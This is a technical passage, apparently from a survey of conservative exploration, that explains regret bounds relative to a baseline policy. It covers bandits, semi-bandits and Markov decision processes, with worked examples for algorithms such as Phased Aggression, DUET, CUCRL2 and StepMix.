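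baseline regret = B(T) − wQ(T) − (1 − w)B(T) = w(B(T) − Q(T)) ≤ wR.

The last step holds because even a baseline that chooses at random cannot earn more on average than the best action. With R = √T and w = 1/√T, the limit is 1 for every T.

The argument requires full information, which lets the learner update the learning policy at every step, even when the baseline acts. A small w therefore does not slow the learning.

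A small w stops the learner from using what it has learned. Over 10,000 steps, w is 0.01. If the best action earns 0.1 more per step than the baseline, the learner misses at least 99% of that difference, and its regret against the best action is about 990. With w held this low, that regret grows in proportion to T.

### Phased Aggression

*Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) presents an algorithm, Phased Aggression, that raises w without raising the limit on baseline regret. The baseline can be any fixed mixture of actions. The algorithm starts with w = 1/R and doubles w whenever the baseline has fallen far enough behind.

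A phase ends when some action leads the baseline by 2R, counting from the start of the phase. The learning policy is at most R behind that action, so it is at least R ahead of the baseline. The learner receives a share w of this lead, so it gains at least wR on the baseline. In the first phase, wR is 1. The next phase doubles w and can lose at most 2, so the first phase's gain covers at least half of that loss. The algorithm restarts the learning policy at the start of each phase so that the limit R applies again.

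Consider a run of 1,048,576 steps (2²⁰), with R = √T = 1,024:

| Phase | Weight w | Most the learner can lose in this phase | Least it has gained in earlier phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/1,024 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4/1,024 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 512/1,024 | 512 | 511 |
| 11 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,023 |

The possible loss exceeds the earlier gains by 1 in every phase, so expected baseline regret is never more than 1.

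Regret to the best action is also bounded. Within a phase, the baseline is less than 2R behind the best action and the learning policy is at most R behind, so a mixture of the two is at most 2R behind. Over log₂R + 1 phases, the total regret is at most 2R(log₂R + 1), or 22,528 in the example. This is 22 times the limit for the no-regret algorithm alone, but only about 2% of the number of steps.

If one action always earns 0.1 more than the baseline, each of the first ten phases lasts 20,480 steps, so the learning policy takes full control only after 204,800 steps, about a fifth of the run.

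### Why the best rate on both measures is impossible

Ordinary no-regret algorithms do badly against a baseline even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose one action earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and another earns 0, 1, 0, 1. Over T steps, each earns T/2, and so does every fixed mixture. A typical no-regret algorithm raises an action's probability by about c/√T, for some constant c, after the action earns 1 and just before it earns 0. The algorithm therefore loses about c/√T every two steps, or about c√T/2 in total.

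Even-Dar and colleagues prove that, for a large family of algorithms, the product of the regret to the best action and the regret to the average is at least of order T. With two actions and rewards of 0 or 1, these algorithms choose their probabilities using only the difference between the actions' totals so far. Suppose that one action wins at every step and the algorithm takes ρ steps to raise that action's probability from 1/2 to 2/3. During those steps it loses at least ρ/3 to the best action, and in at least one of them the probability rises by at least 1/(6ρ). An adversary can then make the lead go back and forth across that point, so that the algorithm puts the higher probability on the action just before it loses and the lower one just before it wins. The algorithm loses at least 1/(6ρ) to the average every two steps, or order T/ρ in total. If such an algorithm has constant baseline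 regret, its regret to the best action must therefore be of order T.

Phased Aggression avoids this limitation because its probabilities also depend on the phase it has reached. D-Prod, a second algorithm in the same paper, avoids it without restarts. It begins with nearly all its weight on the baseline. At every step, it multiplies each action's weight by 1 + η(g − b), where g is the action's reward, b is the baseline's and η is a small learning rate, so an action gains weight only when its reward exceeds the baseline's.

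Neither algorithm quite reaches regret of order √T to the best action, and no algorithm can do so while keeping baseline regret constant. The paper's lower bound has two parts, both of which hold with only two actions and full information:

- Any algorithm with regret O(√T) to the best action has regret of at least order √T to the average of the actions, in the worst case.
- Any algorithm with regret of at most √(T log T)/10 to the best action has regret of at least order T^ε to the average, for some constant ε ≥ 0.02.

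In the proof, the adversary tracks how much the algorithm raises the leading action's probability as the lead grows. If the algorithm raises it sharply, the adversary lets the other action win, and the algorithm loses on the reversal. If the algorithm raises it slowly, the leader keeps winning and the algorithm falls behind the best action.

Keeping baseline regret constant therefore increases regret to the best action by a factor of at least about √(log T). For a fixed number of actions, Phased Aggression increases it by a factor of log T, and the paper does not settle whether the gap between these two factors can be closed.

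The lower bound describes growth rates and matters little at practical lengths. If regret to the best is at most √T over T steps, the proof shows only that the loss to the average is at least about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ × √T. This bound reaches 1 after about 6 × 10³⁰ steps.

### What bandit feedback costs

*The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) showed that the trade-off is far harsher when the learner sees only the reward of the arm it plays. The result holds even without an adversary, when each arm has a fixed mean reward with normally distributed noise.

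Suppose a learner chooses among K arms for T steps, and let Rᵢ be its worst-case regret to arm i. The *Pareto frontier* consists of the achievable lists R₁, …, R_K in which no entry can be lowered without raising another. Up to constant factors, a list is achievable exactly when every Rᵢ is at least the smaller of T and the sum of T/Rⱼ over the other arms j. With two arms, this means that R₁ × R₂ must be at least T. Over 10,000 steps, a learner can have regret of about 100 to both arms, or 10 to the default arm and 1,000 to the other. Reducing regret to the default arm to 1 raises regret to the other arm to order 10,000, which is about as much as if the learner never learned. With more arms, regret of B to the default arm forces regret of order KT/B to some other arm.

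Unbalanced MOSS, which broke the conservative constraint early in Wu and colleagues' simulations, comes from this paper. It reaches every point on the frontier up to a constant. The algorithm works like UCB but subtracts Rᵢ/T from each arm's score. In the example with targets of 10 and 1,000, it subtracts 0.001 from the default arm's score and 0.1 from the alternative's. Once the alternative has been tried 100 times, its bonus for uncertainty vanishes, so the learner plays it only if its average reward is high enough to make up for the subtraction.

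Lattimore calls the results "elegant, but disappointing". With full information, a learner can have constant regret to one favoured action while only slightly increasing its regret to the others, because it learns about actions without playing them. A learner with bandit feedback has to play an untried action to learn about it, which risks losing reward.

Hu and colleagues give a version with explicit constants. The baseline always plays action 1, which earns 1/2 every time. Action 2 earns 1 or 0, with a mean of either 1/2 − ε or 1/2 + ε. Suppose the learner may lose at most B to the baseline, where B is at least 1. If action 2 is worse, each trial of it loses ε on average, so the learner can try it at most B/ε times on average. It needs about 1/ε² trials to tell the two cases apart. For ε = 1/(22B), the limit is 22B² trials, which is too few to distinguish the cases reliably. If action 2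 is better, the learner therefore still has a probability of more than 0.13 of playing it in at most half of the T steps, and its expected regret against the best action is at least T/(330B).

This holds whenever B is below √T/30. With B = 10, regret to the best is at least 303,000 after a billion steps, nearly ten times √T. Letting B grow like log T helps little, because regret to the best must still be at least of order T/log T.

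Conservative UCB avoids this problem because its fractional constraint allows the loss to grow in proportion to T, so the algorithm can explore extensively over a long run.

### How coverage restores the constant

The lower bound above depends on a baseline that never plays action 2. Müller and colleagues found that constant baseline regret is possible under bandit feedback if the baseline has coverage, meaning it plays every action with probability at least some δ > 0. Suppose a website shows its usual page to 85% of visitors and each of three other pages to 5%. A learner that follows this baseline sees clicks on all four pages without losing anything relative to the baseline.

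To compare the pages fairly, the learner divides each reward by the probability of showing the page that earned it. If it shows a page with probability 0.05 and earns 1, it records 20 for that page, and when it shows a different page, it records 0 for this one. The records are noisy, but their average matches the true average reward (0.05 × 20 = 1). While w is at most 1/2, the learner shows every page with probability at least δ/2, so no record exceeds 2/δ, or 40 in the example.

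Müller and colleagues run Phased Aggression on these estimates. The estimates are noisier than the true rewards, so R must be larger, at √(2T ln A)/δ for A actions. Expected baseline regret is still at most 1, and regret to the best action is of order √T/δ, up to logarithmic factors. The learner must know T in advance to set R.

With four pages, δ = 0.05 and a million steps, R is about 33,000. If the best page earns 0.1 more per step than the baseline, the first phase lasts about 670,000 steps, during which the learning policy chooses the page about 20 times. The general limit on regret to the best exceeds a million, so any learner would satisfy it. The baseline is very well protected, but the learner hardly improves on it within the run.

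Any algorithm with constant baseline regret must have regret to the best of at least order √(T/δ) for some baselines, provided δ is not tiny. The proof uses a baseline that plays action 2 with probability δ. The learner can try action 2 only about δT times, plus a small number of extra trials, so it cannot detect an advantage smaller than about 1/√(δT). Missing an advantage of that size at each of T steps adds up to regret of about √(T/δ). The algorithm's dependence on δ is worse, at 1/δ instead of 1/√δ. For rewards from a fixed distribution, the paper closes this gap with a separate algorithm.

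Many existing controllers are deterministic and so have no coverage. Their owners can add random actions, but the guarantee then compares the learner with the randomised controller. If the three extra pages in the example earn 0.2 less than the usual one, showing them to 15% of visitors lowers the average reward by 0.03 per step, or 30,000 in total over a million steps. A learner that stays within 1 of this baseline could be 30,001 behind the original policy. Coverage is therefore most useful when the existing policy already randomises for other reasons.

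In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy plays each move with probability 1/3, so δ is 1/3. A player in a symmetric zero-sum game like this one risks losing order √T with a no-regret algorithm. If she uses the equilibrium as her baseline, she loses at most a constant amount in expectation over any number of rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, that amount is twice the stake of one round. Against a fixed opponent with a weakness, her winnings grow in proportion to T.

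Suppose the opponent plays rock in every round for a million rounds. The equilibrium strategy wins nothing on average. If the estimates match the true rewards, the learner goes through 13 phases of about 18,000 rounds each. The learning policy then has full control after roughly 230,000 rounds and can win nearly one stake per round for the remaining 770,000 or so.

If an equilibrium strategy never uses some actions, the learner can restrict itself to the actions it does use. This keeps the constant limit on losses, but the learner can then profit only from mistakes that those actions can exploit. Müller and colleagues tested this version in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, over 1,000 rounds, repeated five times. Against an opponent who bluffed whenever he held the lowest card, the equilibrium strategy gained nothing, while a standard no-regret algorithm lost money at first and then began to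 win. The new algorithm performed like the equilibrium strategy at first, then won at about the same rate as the no-regret algorithm, without the initial loss. The test was small, and the opponents did not adapt. An opponent who notices that he is losing can switch to the equilibrium, so the linear gain depends on his continuing to play badly, though the constant limit on losses holds either way.

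### When the length and difficulty of the run are unknown

Phased Aggression and its bandit version both need a value for R, which is set for the worst case. This value is larger than necessary when the rewards come from a fixed distribution and one action is clearly best. A good full-information algorithm then has regret of order (log A)/Δ however long the run, where Δ is the gap between the best action and the next best. With ten actions and Δ = 0.1, this is about 23, ignoring constants. A learner that sets R to 1,000 because the run might last a million steps would still wait for the baseline to fall 2,000 behind before each doubling.

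COMPASS-Hedge, published in March 2026 in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, estimates R as it learns. It works with full information and uses Hedge, a standard no-regret algorithm that gives exponentially more weight to actions with higher totals. The learner starts with a budget of 2 for Hedge's regret. If Hedge's regret exceeds the budget, the learner at least doubles the budget, restarts Hedge and cuts w to a low value. If Hedge stays within the budget while the baseline falls more than twice the budget behind the best action, the learner doubles w.

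Each time the budget increases, the learner loses the surplus it could count on, so each increase can add to baseline regret. The budget can double only about log T times. The theorem gives baseline regret of order log² T in any environment, without requiring coverage or a known horizon. With the number of actions held fixed, regret to the best is of order √T log² T against an adversary and log² T/Δ when rewards come from a fixed distribution with a unique best action. The adversarial bound also assumes that, over any n steps, the adversary's reactions to the learner's history change the expected rewards by a total of at most order √n.

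The paper tests COMPASS-Hedge on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024. The method stayed close to a fund that tracks the whole market, while two versions of Hedge fell well behind the fund. It also came closer than they did to NVIDIA, the best single stock in hindsight. The test covers one price history from one market, so it shows that the method can work on real data but is little evidence of how often it would.

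The extra logarithms may not be necessary. A learner that needs only two of the three guarantees can avoid some of these logarithms. The paper suggests that an update like D-Prod's, which compares each action directly with the baseline, might avoid them while providing all three guarantees, but nobody has yet proved this.

### DUET's two tests

DUET (Doubling Under Empirical Tests), which Hu and colleagues introduced after COMPASS-Hedge, extends the idea to partial feedback. It handles actions made up of several components, such as a route made of road segments or a page showing several products. The learner's total loss is the sum of the chosen components' losses. The learner observes each of these losses separately, which is called *semi-bandit feedback*. An ordinary bandit is the special case in which every action has one component.

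Coverage then applies to components instead of whole actions. Suppose a shop shows two of three products at a time, and its baseline shows A with B half of the time and B with C otherwise. The baseline never shows A with C, but the learner sees results for each product and can estimate that pair by adding the results for A and C. Here δ is 1/2, the probability that the baseline shows its least shown product. Similarly, a network may have a vast number of routes, but the baseline only needs to use each segment on some route.

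After each step, DUET estimates how far the learning policy and the baseline have each fallen behind the best fixed action since the phase began. It then applies two tests in order:

1. If the learning policy is behind by more than the current budget, DUET doubles the *budget*, restarts the learning policy and sets w back to a low value.
2. Otherwise, if the baseline is behind by more than four times the budget and w is below 1, DUET doubles *w* and restarts the learning policy with the same budget.

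If neither condition holds, the learner continues. In an ordinary bandit with a budget of 8, w starts at 1/8 and can rise to 1/4, 1/2 and 1. When DUET doubles w, the baseline is more than 32 behind the best action and the learning policy is at most 8 behind, so the learning policy leads the baseline by more than 24. The learner gains at least 3 from this lead in the first phase, 6 in the second and 12 in the third. In the current phase, it can lose at most 2, 4, 8 or 16, depending on w. If DUET abandons the budget during the first phase, the learner has lost at most 2. If it reaches the fourth phase, the learner has lost at most 16 in that phase and gained at least 21 in the earlier ones. Each budget therefore adds at most 2 to estimated baseline regret, and the number of budgets grows like log T.

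DUET ends a phase when the estimates look extreme, and extreme estimates are often partly due to chance, so the proof cannot rely on a regret bound for a phase of fixed length. Hu and colleagues prove bounds that hold at the moment a test ends the phase. They use one learning algorithm while the baseline still supplies observations and another when w reaches 1 and the baseline stops supplying them.

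The same algorithm has three guarantees at once. For a fixed set of actions:

- expected baseline regret is of order log T;
- expected regret to any fixed action is of order √(T/δ) log³ T against an adversary;
- if rewards come from a fixed distribution with a unique best action, expected regret to that action is of order log⁴ T/(δΔ).

DUET does not need T, Δ or the type of environment as input. It requires coverage, and the adversary must not see the current random draw.

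| | Phased Aggression | Müller and colleagues | COMPASS-Hedge | DUET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Full information | Bandit | Full information | Semi-bandit |
| Coverage | Not needed | Every action | Not needed | Every component |
| Horizon | Known | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Adversary | Any reward sequence | Cannot see the current draw | Reacts mildly to the past (for regret to the best) | Cannot see the current draw |
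| Baseline regret | At most 1 | At most 1 | Order log² T | Order log T |
| Regret to the best, adversary | Order √T log T | Order √T/δ, times logarithms | Order √T log² T | Order √(T/δ) log³ T |
| Regret to the best, fixed distribution | No faster rate | Order √T, with a separate algorithm | Order log² T/Δ | Order log⁴ T/(δΔ) |

For a four-armed bandit with δ = 0.05, DUET's theorem limits expected baseline regret to only 58 over a million steps and 78 over a billion. Its limits on regret to the best arm are much looser. Even if the unspecified constant in the adversarial bound is 1, that bound is smaller than the number of steps only in runs of about a trillion steps or more. DUET may learn far faster than that in practice, but the paper includes no experiments.

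## What changes when actions affect later states?

After trying another arm, a bandit learner can return to the default arm, whose rewards are unaffected by the earlier choice. In a Markov decision process, returning to the baseline policy does not put the learner in the state it would have reached by following the baseline throughout. Wu and colleagues expected strategies like theirs to carry over from bandits to reinforcement learning. They do, but the learner has to estimate where its actions lead, and the budget test becomes harder to state and to pass.

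Suppose a junction's timing plan, the baseline, earns 0.5 per step in normal traffic. An alternative action earns 0.6 once by clearing a long queue on the main road, but it blocks the side streets, so the timing plan earns only 0.2 per step for the next 20 steps. With α = 0.1, the conservative constraint requires 0.45 per step. The action would pass a test of its immediate reward because it seems to add 0.15 to the budget. But when the learner returns to the baseline, each of those 20 steps lowers the budget by 0.25 instead of raising it by 0.05. The total loss is 4.85, so the learner needs 97 baseline steps in normal traffic to build up enough budget to try the action.

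### Which constraint can a learner check?

Garcelon and colleagues extended conservative exploration from bandits to Markov decision processes. For a task that continues without episodes, they considered four ways to write the constraint and rejected three.

The simplest way to extend the constraint is to replace each arm's mean reward with a policy's *gain*, its long-run average reward per step. But a policy can take a long time to reach that average. For example, a policy that earns nothing for 20 steps while it moves the system into a better state, and 0.9 per step after that, has a gain of 0.9. A learner that switched every 20 steps to another policy of this kind, each heading for a different state, would easily satisfy the constraint but earn nothing.

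A constraint on the rewards actually received avoids this problem, but even the optimal policy can break it through bad luck.

The third candidate constrains the learner's expected total reward, averaged over every way the run could have gone. This accounts for both luck and the effect of actions on later states. But the learner observes only one run, and in another it would have observed different rewards and chosen different policies. It could build a model of the environment and simulate its own learning process many times, but the error in the estimated total would be about t times the error in the model. The model's error does not shrink fast enough to offset this factor, so the estimate gets worse as the run goes on.

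Garcelon and colleagues chose a constraint that treats the learner's actual sequence of policies as fixed and compares its expected total reward with the baseline's over the same period, starting from the same state. Taking expectations averages out randomness in the rewards and transitions, and slow starts count in full. The learner can estimate both totals from the data of a single run. As with Conservative UCB's limit on mean rewards, the constraint can hold only with high probability, because the learner's choice of policies still depends on random outcomes.

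### CUCRL2

Their algorithm, CUCRL2, adds a budget test to UCRL2, a standard algorithm that applies UCB's optimism to whole models of the environment. The learner knows the baseline's gain and its *span*, which is the largest difference that the starting state can make to the policy's total reward over a long run. CUCRL2 divides the run into stretches and uses one policy in each. At the start of a stretch, it does the following:

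1. It uses all its data, including data from baseline steps, to form a set of plausible models. Each model specifies the mean reward and the next-state probabilities for every action in every state. With high probability, the set contains the true model.
2. It finds the *optimistic policy*, the one with the highest gain in any plausible model.
3. It computes the lowest gain that this policy has in any plausible model, and the span that goes with it. It has already done the same for the policies of earlier stretches. If a policy ran for n steps, with lowest gain g and span s, its expected reward was at least ng − s, whatever state it started in.
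4. It adds up these lower bounds and compares the sum with 1 − α times the most the baseline could have been expected to earn, which is its gain times the number of steps, plus its span. The learner does not know how long the next stretch will last. It therefore includes any loss the optimistic policy might cause over the longest possible stretch, and ignores any gain.
5. If the sum is large enough, it runs the optimistic policy. Otherwise, it runs the baseline.

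The stretch ends when it is one step longer than the previous one, or earlier if the learner has taken some action in some state more often during it than in all earlier stretches together.

Garcelon and colleagues tested the algorithm on an inventory problem. A manager with room for six items decides each month how many to order, before she knows the demand. The baseline policy orders up to a target stock of four items. It has a gain of 0.565 and a span of 0.651, while the optimal policy has a gain of 0.603.

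These figures show how pessimistic the test is. With α = 0.1, a baseline stretch adds 0.0565 per step to the computed budget but subtracts the span of 0.651 once, so it raises the computed budget only if it lasts at least 12 steps. The first stretch lasts one step, and each later one can be at most one step longer than the one before. The computed budget therefore stays negative for about 280 steps. By then the true budget has risen to about 16, because the learner has only followed the baseline. If the learner values its first optimistic policy at zero, it needs close to 900 baseline steps before it can run that policy, compared with nine for a bandit learner with the same α.

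CUCRL2's regret relative to the best policy is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, like that of UCRL2. But the bound on the number of baseline steps also grows like √T, whereas the bound for Conservative UCB grows only logarithmically. One reason is that the number of stretches can grow like √T, and the test subtracts a span for every stretch. The bound is too loose to be informative over a practical run. For the inventory problem with α = 0.1, it exceeds 75,000 baseline steps in a run of 70,000 steps.

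The proof assumes that the Markov decision process is *ergodic*, meaning that every policy keeps visiting every state. UCRL2 needs a much weaker condition: for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. CUCRL2 needs the stronger condition because it must put a lower bound on what its past policies earned, and it can't do this usefully for a policy that might have got stuck somewhere. Few real systems are ergodic. Even the inventory problem seems to fail the condition, since a manager who never orders anything runs out of stock and stays out of stock. Garcelon and colleagues left open whether a conservative learner can do without the assumption.

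In 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 satisfied the constraint at every α tested. Ordinary UCRL2 violated it in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps, particularly when α was small. CUCRL2's regret at first grew as fast as the baseline's, by 0.038 per step, and this phase lasted longer for smaller α. The algorithm then mixed optimistic stretches with baseline ones, and eventually behaved like UCRL2. In these runs, CUCRL2 re-evaluated all its earlier policies with its latest model at the start of each stretch. This re-evaluation makes the test less pessimistic, but the proof of the regret bound does not cover it.

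### Episodes and the price of the constraint

In many tasks, every episode begins in the same state, so a bad policy can do no damage beyond the end of its episode. The learner can treat each policy as an arm whose mean reward is the policy's *value*, the expected total reward of an episode. The constraint then requires the values of the policies used so far to add up to at least 1 − α times the baseline's total. The test no longer involves spans or stretches, and the ergodicity assumption is no longer needed. Garcelon and colleagues added this constraint to UCB-VI, an optimistic algorithm for episodic tasks, and proved that the number of episodes using the baseline grows only logarithmically.

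Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large a budget such a learner needs. Their argument uses only the regret of an unconstrained algorithm, so it applies equally to bandits and to Markov decision processes. Let V₀ be the baseline's value and Δ₀ the amount by which the best policy's value exceeds it. The best policy beats the requirement by αV₀ + Δ₀ per episode. If an unconstrained algorithm has regret of at most C√n after n episodes, it can therefore be short of the requirement by at most

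C√n − (αV₀ + Δ₀)n.

The first term grows more slowly than the second, so the shortfall reaches a maximum of C²/(4(αV₀ + Δ₀)) and then shrinks. Suppose the baseline earns 5 per episode, the best policy earns 6, α is 0.1 and C is 60. The shortfall is at most 60√n − 1.5n. This bound peaks at 600 after 400 episodes and falls to zero after 1,600. Each baseline episode adds 0.5 to the budget, so 1,200 of them are enough to cover a run of any length, and they add 1,200 to regret.

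This gives a two-stage algorithm that plays the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, then runs the unconstrained algorithm without further tests. Wu and colleagues' BudgetFirst also starts with the baseline, but plays it for longer in longer runs. Yang and colleagues showed that the length of this first stage need not depend on the horizon. Their algorithm requires the value of Δ₀, but an owner who doesn't know the best policy is unlikely to know how much better it is than the baseline. A second algorithm uses lower confidence bounds, as Conservative UCB does, and achieves the same order of regret without requiring Δ₀.

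The lower bound comes from nearly the same calculation. Suppose that every algorithm has regret of at least ξ√n on some problem. To explore, a conservative learner then needs a budget of order ξ²/(αV₀ + Δ₀), and can earn it only by playing the baseline about ξ²/(αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀)) times. If it does so, it loses Δ₀ each time. If it does not, it can't explore enough without breaking the constraint. Its regret on some problem is therefore at least of order

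ξ√T + ξ²Δ₀ / (αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀)).

This lower bound has the same form as the upper bound, with ξ in place of C. The two bounds match, up to logarithmic factors, for bandits, linear bandits and Markov decision processes with a limited number of states. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, C and ξ are both of order √(H³SA). Garcelon and colleagues' bound on the regret added by the constraint in episodic tasks was larger by a factor of SH², which is 2,000 for 20 states and ten steps.

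The second term reflects the regret that caution adds. If the baseline is nearly optimal, Δ₀ is close to zero and following the baseline adds little regret. If Δ₀ is much larger than αV₀, the term is close to ξ²/(αV₀), so halving α roughly doubles it.

The formal model behind the result assumes that a baseline episode gives a fixed reward and then ends, so the learner gets no data from it. Real baseline episodes do provide data, and if the baseline visits useful states or randomises its actions, the constraint could hinder learning less than this bound implies.

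### A limit for every episode

A limit on the running total lets the learner concentrate its losses in a single episode. With α = 0.1, the learner can follow the baseline for nine episodes, earn nothing in the tenth, and still meet the limit. If each episode is the treatment of one patient, a single patient may bear the whole loss. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that the earlier algorithms follow the baseline until the limit leaves enough room, then explore for an entire episode.

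*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* instead requires that, with high probability, the policy used in every one of the K episodes have a value of at least γ. The owner chooses γ below the baseline's value V₀, leaving the positive slack κ = V₀ − γ that the guarantee requires. If κ were zero, the learner could deviate from the baseline only in ways it already knew to be harmless. The learner needs to know γ but not V₀.

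Under this constraint, good performance in earlier episodes can't make up for poor performance later, so the paper's algorithm, StepMix, adjusts how much of each episode it devotes to exploration. It first computes an optimistic policy. It then considers H + 1 candidate policies, one for each h from H down to 0, which follow the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy for the rest. StepMix computes a lower confidence bound on each candidate's value, selects the smallest h for which the bound is at least γ, and mixes that candidate with the next one, which follows the baseline for one fewer step.

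Take an episode of three steps with γ = 2.2:

| Baseline steps first | Then optimistic steps | Lower bound on value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The candidate with two baseline steps passes, and the one with a single baseline step fails. They differ only at step 2, so StepMix follows the baseline at step 1 and the optimistic policy at step 3. At step 2 it follows the optimistic policy with probability 0.2 and the baseline with probability 0.8. The lower bound for this mixture is 0.8 × 2.3 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 2.2, which equals the limit. If no candidate passes, the learner plays the baseline until it has more data.

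Following the baseline for h steps and the best policy afterwards is always at least as good as following the baseline throughout. With enough data, the lower bounds therefore rise above γ, and the learner follows the optimistic policy for more of the episode. It needs the baseline or a mixture in only a limited number of episodes.

Up to logarithmic factors, StepMix's regret to the best policy over K episodes is at most of order

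√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ₀(1/κ² + S/κ).

The first term matches the best possible rate without any constraint, and the other terms do not grow with K. Two earlier algorithms, designed for limits on a separate cost, also avoid violations in every episode, but the main term in their bounds has an extra factor of 1/κ.

Yang and colleagues' lower bound applies here too, since a learner that meets the limit in every episode also meets it in total. With κ in place of αV₀, the bound is of order √(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)). StepMix is near-optimal in the sense that the main term of its upper bound matches that of the lower bound. The regret added by the constraint may still be far from the minimum. With 20 states, κ = 0.5 and Δ₀ = 1, the factor multiplying H³SAΔ₀ is 44 in the upper bound and 1.3 in the lower one. Nobody has shown in this work whether the stricter constraint forces more regret or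 the analysis is loose.

A variant called EpsMix has guarantees of the same order. At the start of each episode, it chooses at random between the baseline and the optimistic policy, then follows that policy throughout. The expected reward averaged over this random choice meets the limit, but an episode that uses the optimistic policy may have an expected reward below γ. EpsMix would be a poor choice for the patients in the earlier example, since some of them would get a treatment policy that has not passed the test.

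The tests used randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and three steps per episode. Over ten trials per setting, StepMix and EpsMix never broke the limit and both reached the optimal policy, whereas an unconstrained algorithm broke it in early episodes. In other experiments, the learner didn't have the baseline policy and first derived a policy from 5,000 or 8,000 episodes recorded under it. Its performance hardly changed. The theory for this case reserves half of the slack to cover errors in the derived policy, and requires the number of recorded episodes to be of order H⁵SA divided by the square of the remaining slack.

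### A limit within each episode

Xu and colleagues apply a stricter limit, which does not let good steps make up for bad ones even within an episode. At every step, they compare the expected reward for the rest of the episode from following the baseline with that from taking the learner's action and then following the baseline. If the learner's action gives a lower expected reward, the difference counts as a loss. The sum of these losses must stay below a budget η in every episode. This is a form of one-sided baseline regret, but noise does not inflate it because it uses expected rewards. It also counts the harm from leading the system into a bad state, because the expected rewards include what happens afterwards.

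The baseline is also updated after every episode, using all the data so far. Once the learner has found a better treatment, it is then compared with that treatment instead of the original policy.

A learner that explores at the start of each episode until the budget runs out, then switches to the baseline, would satisfy this limit but rarely explore states that occur late in an episode. Its regret could then grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Xu and colleagues' algorithm instead records the state in which it stopped exploring. In the next episode, it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again, then resumes exploring with a fresh budget. Several real episodes together thus provide one full exploratory episode. This delay multiplies regret by a constant but does not change how fast it grows with the number of episodes.

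The method needs two strong assumptions. First, every policy must reach any state from any other in at most H/2 steps on average, because otherwise the learner might never reach the state it needs. Second, no single action, in any state, may cause a loss of more than η/2. A drug that can seriously harm a patient in one dose violates the second assumption unless η is so large that the limit offers little protection. In experiments on tasks modelled on the treatment of sepsis and HIV, the algorithm learned about as efficiently as existing methods and exceeded the limit much less often.

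### Evaluating policies without a model

Most of the algorithms so far estimate a reward and a set of next-state probabilities for every action in every state. They can't do this when the state is a continuous quantity, such as the position and speed of a car. COPTIMIST, the algorithm in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023), instead estimates a new policy's value from stored episodes, using *importance sampling*. It multiplies the total reward of each episode by a weight that reflects how much more likely the episode would be under the new policy than under the policies that generated the data. The environment's probabilities are the same in both cases and cancel out, so the learner doesn't need to know them.

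For example, suppose an old policy chose each of two recorded actions with probability 0.5, and the new one would choose each with probability 0.8. The episode gets a weight of (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 2.56. These products can become very large over long episodes. If the new policy is only 10% more likely to choose each recorded action, the weight after 300 steps is more than two trillion, and a single episode can dominate the estimate. COPTIMIST caps the weights, which introduces some bias but makes the estimates much less erratic. In the experiments, it also drew a policy's parameters at random once per episode and kept them fixed until the end. The weight then depends only on the probability of drawing those parameters, not on a product over steps.

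COPTIMIST uses these estimates and their confidence intervals to propose the policy with the highest upper bound. It then applies the usual test, playing the baseline if the lower bounds for all policies used so far add up to less than the constraint requires. The number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically with K. Under the most favourable conditions, regret to the best policy in the chosen class is of order √K. The proof requires the policies in the class to be similar enough that episodes from one are informative about the others. This requirement resembles coverage, but it must hold for every policy the learner might use, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will choose.

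Avoiding a model slowed learning where one was available. On a three-by-four grid, neither COPTIMIST nor the conservative version of UCB-VI broke the constraint, but COPTIMIST had higher regret even though it had a considerably easier problem. Every policy it could choose took the optimal action with some probability and other actions otherwise, so it only had to learn how high that probability should be.

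The advantage appeared in MountainCar, a task with continuous states in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. UCB-VI cannot run there because it needs a finite table of states. COPTIMIST learned almost as well as its unconstrained version and never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained version broke it for a time. But α was 0.5, so the learner had to collect only half as much reward as the baseline. Daoudi and colleagues also capped the width of the confidence intervals, because the theoretical widths can make the learner too pessimistic, and the guarantee does not cover the capped version.

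For larger problems, Daoudi and colleagues proposed a looser scheme, in which any deep reinforcement learning algorithm generates policies and separate neural networks estimate their values. They measured uncertainty by how much these estimates differed. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, the learner stayed close to the baseline early on, while the unconstrained version fell far below it, and still reached the maximum reward. On two simulated running robots, the learner met the constraint most of the time. The networks tended to overestimate values, so they had to set a stricter limit inside the test than the one they wanted to satisfy. Each result is an average of three runs.

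### Large state spaces with guarantees

A learner can keep a formal guarantee in a large state space if it can assume some structure. In a *linear* Markov decision process, d known features of each state and action determine the mean reward and the next-state probabilities, much as they determine rewards in a linear bandit. The number of states can then be infinite. Yang and colleagues' method applies to this case, but their upper and lower bounds no longer match. For T episodes, the main terms are of order √(d³H⁴T) and √(d²H³T), a factor of √(dH) apart. Bounds for unconstrained algorithms had a similar gap at the time.

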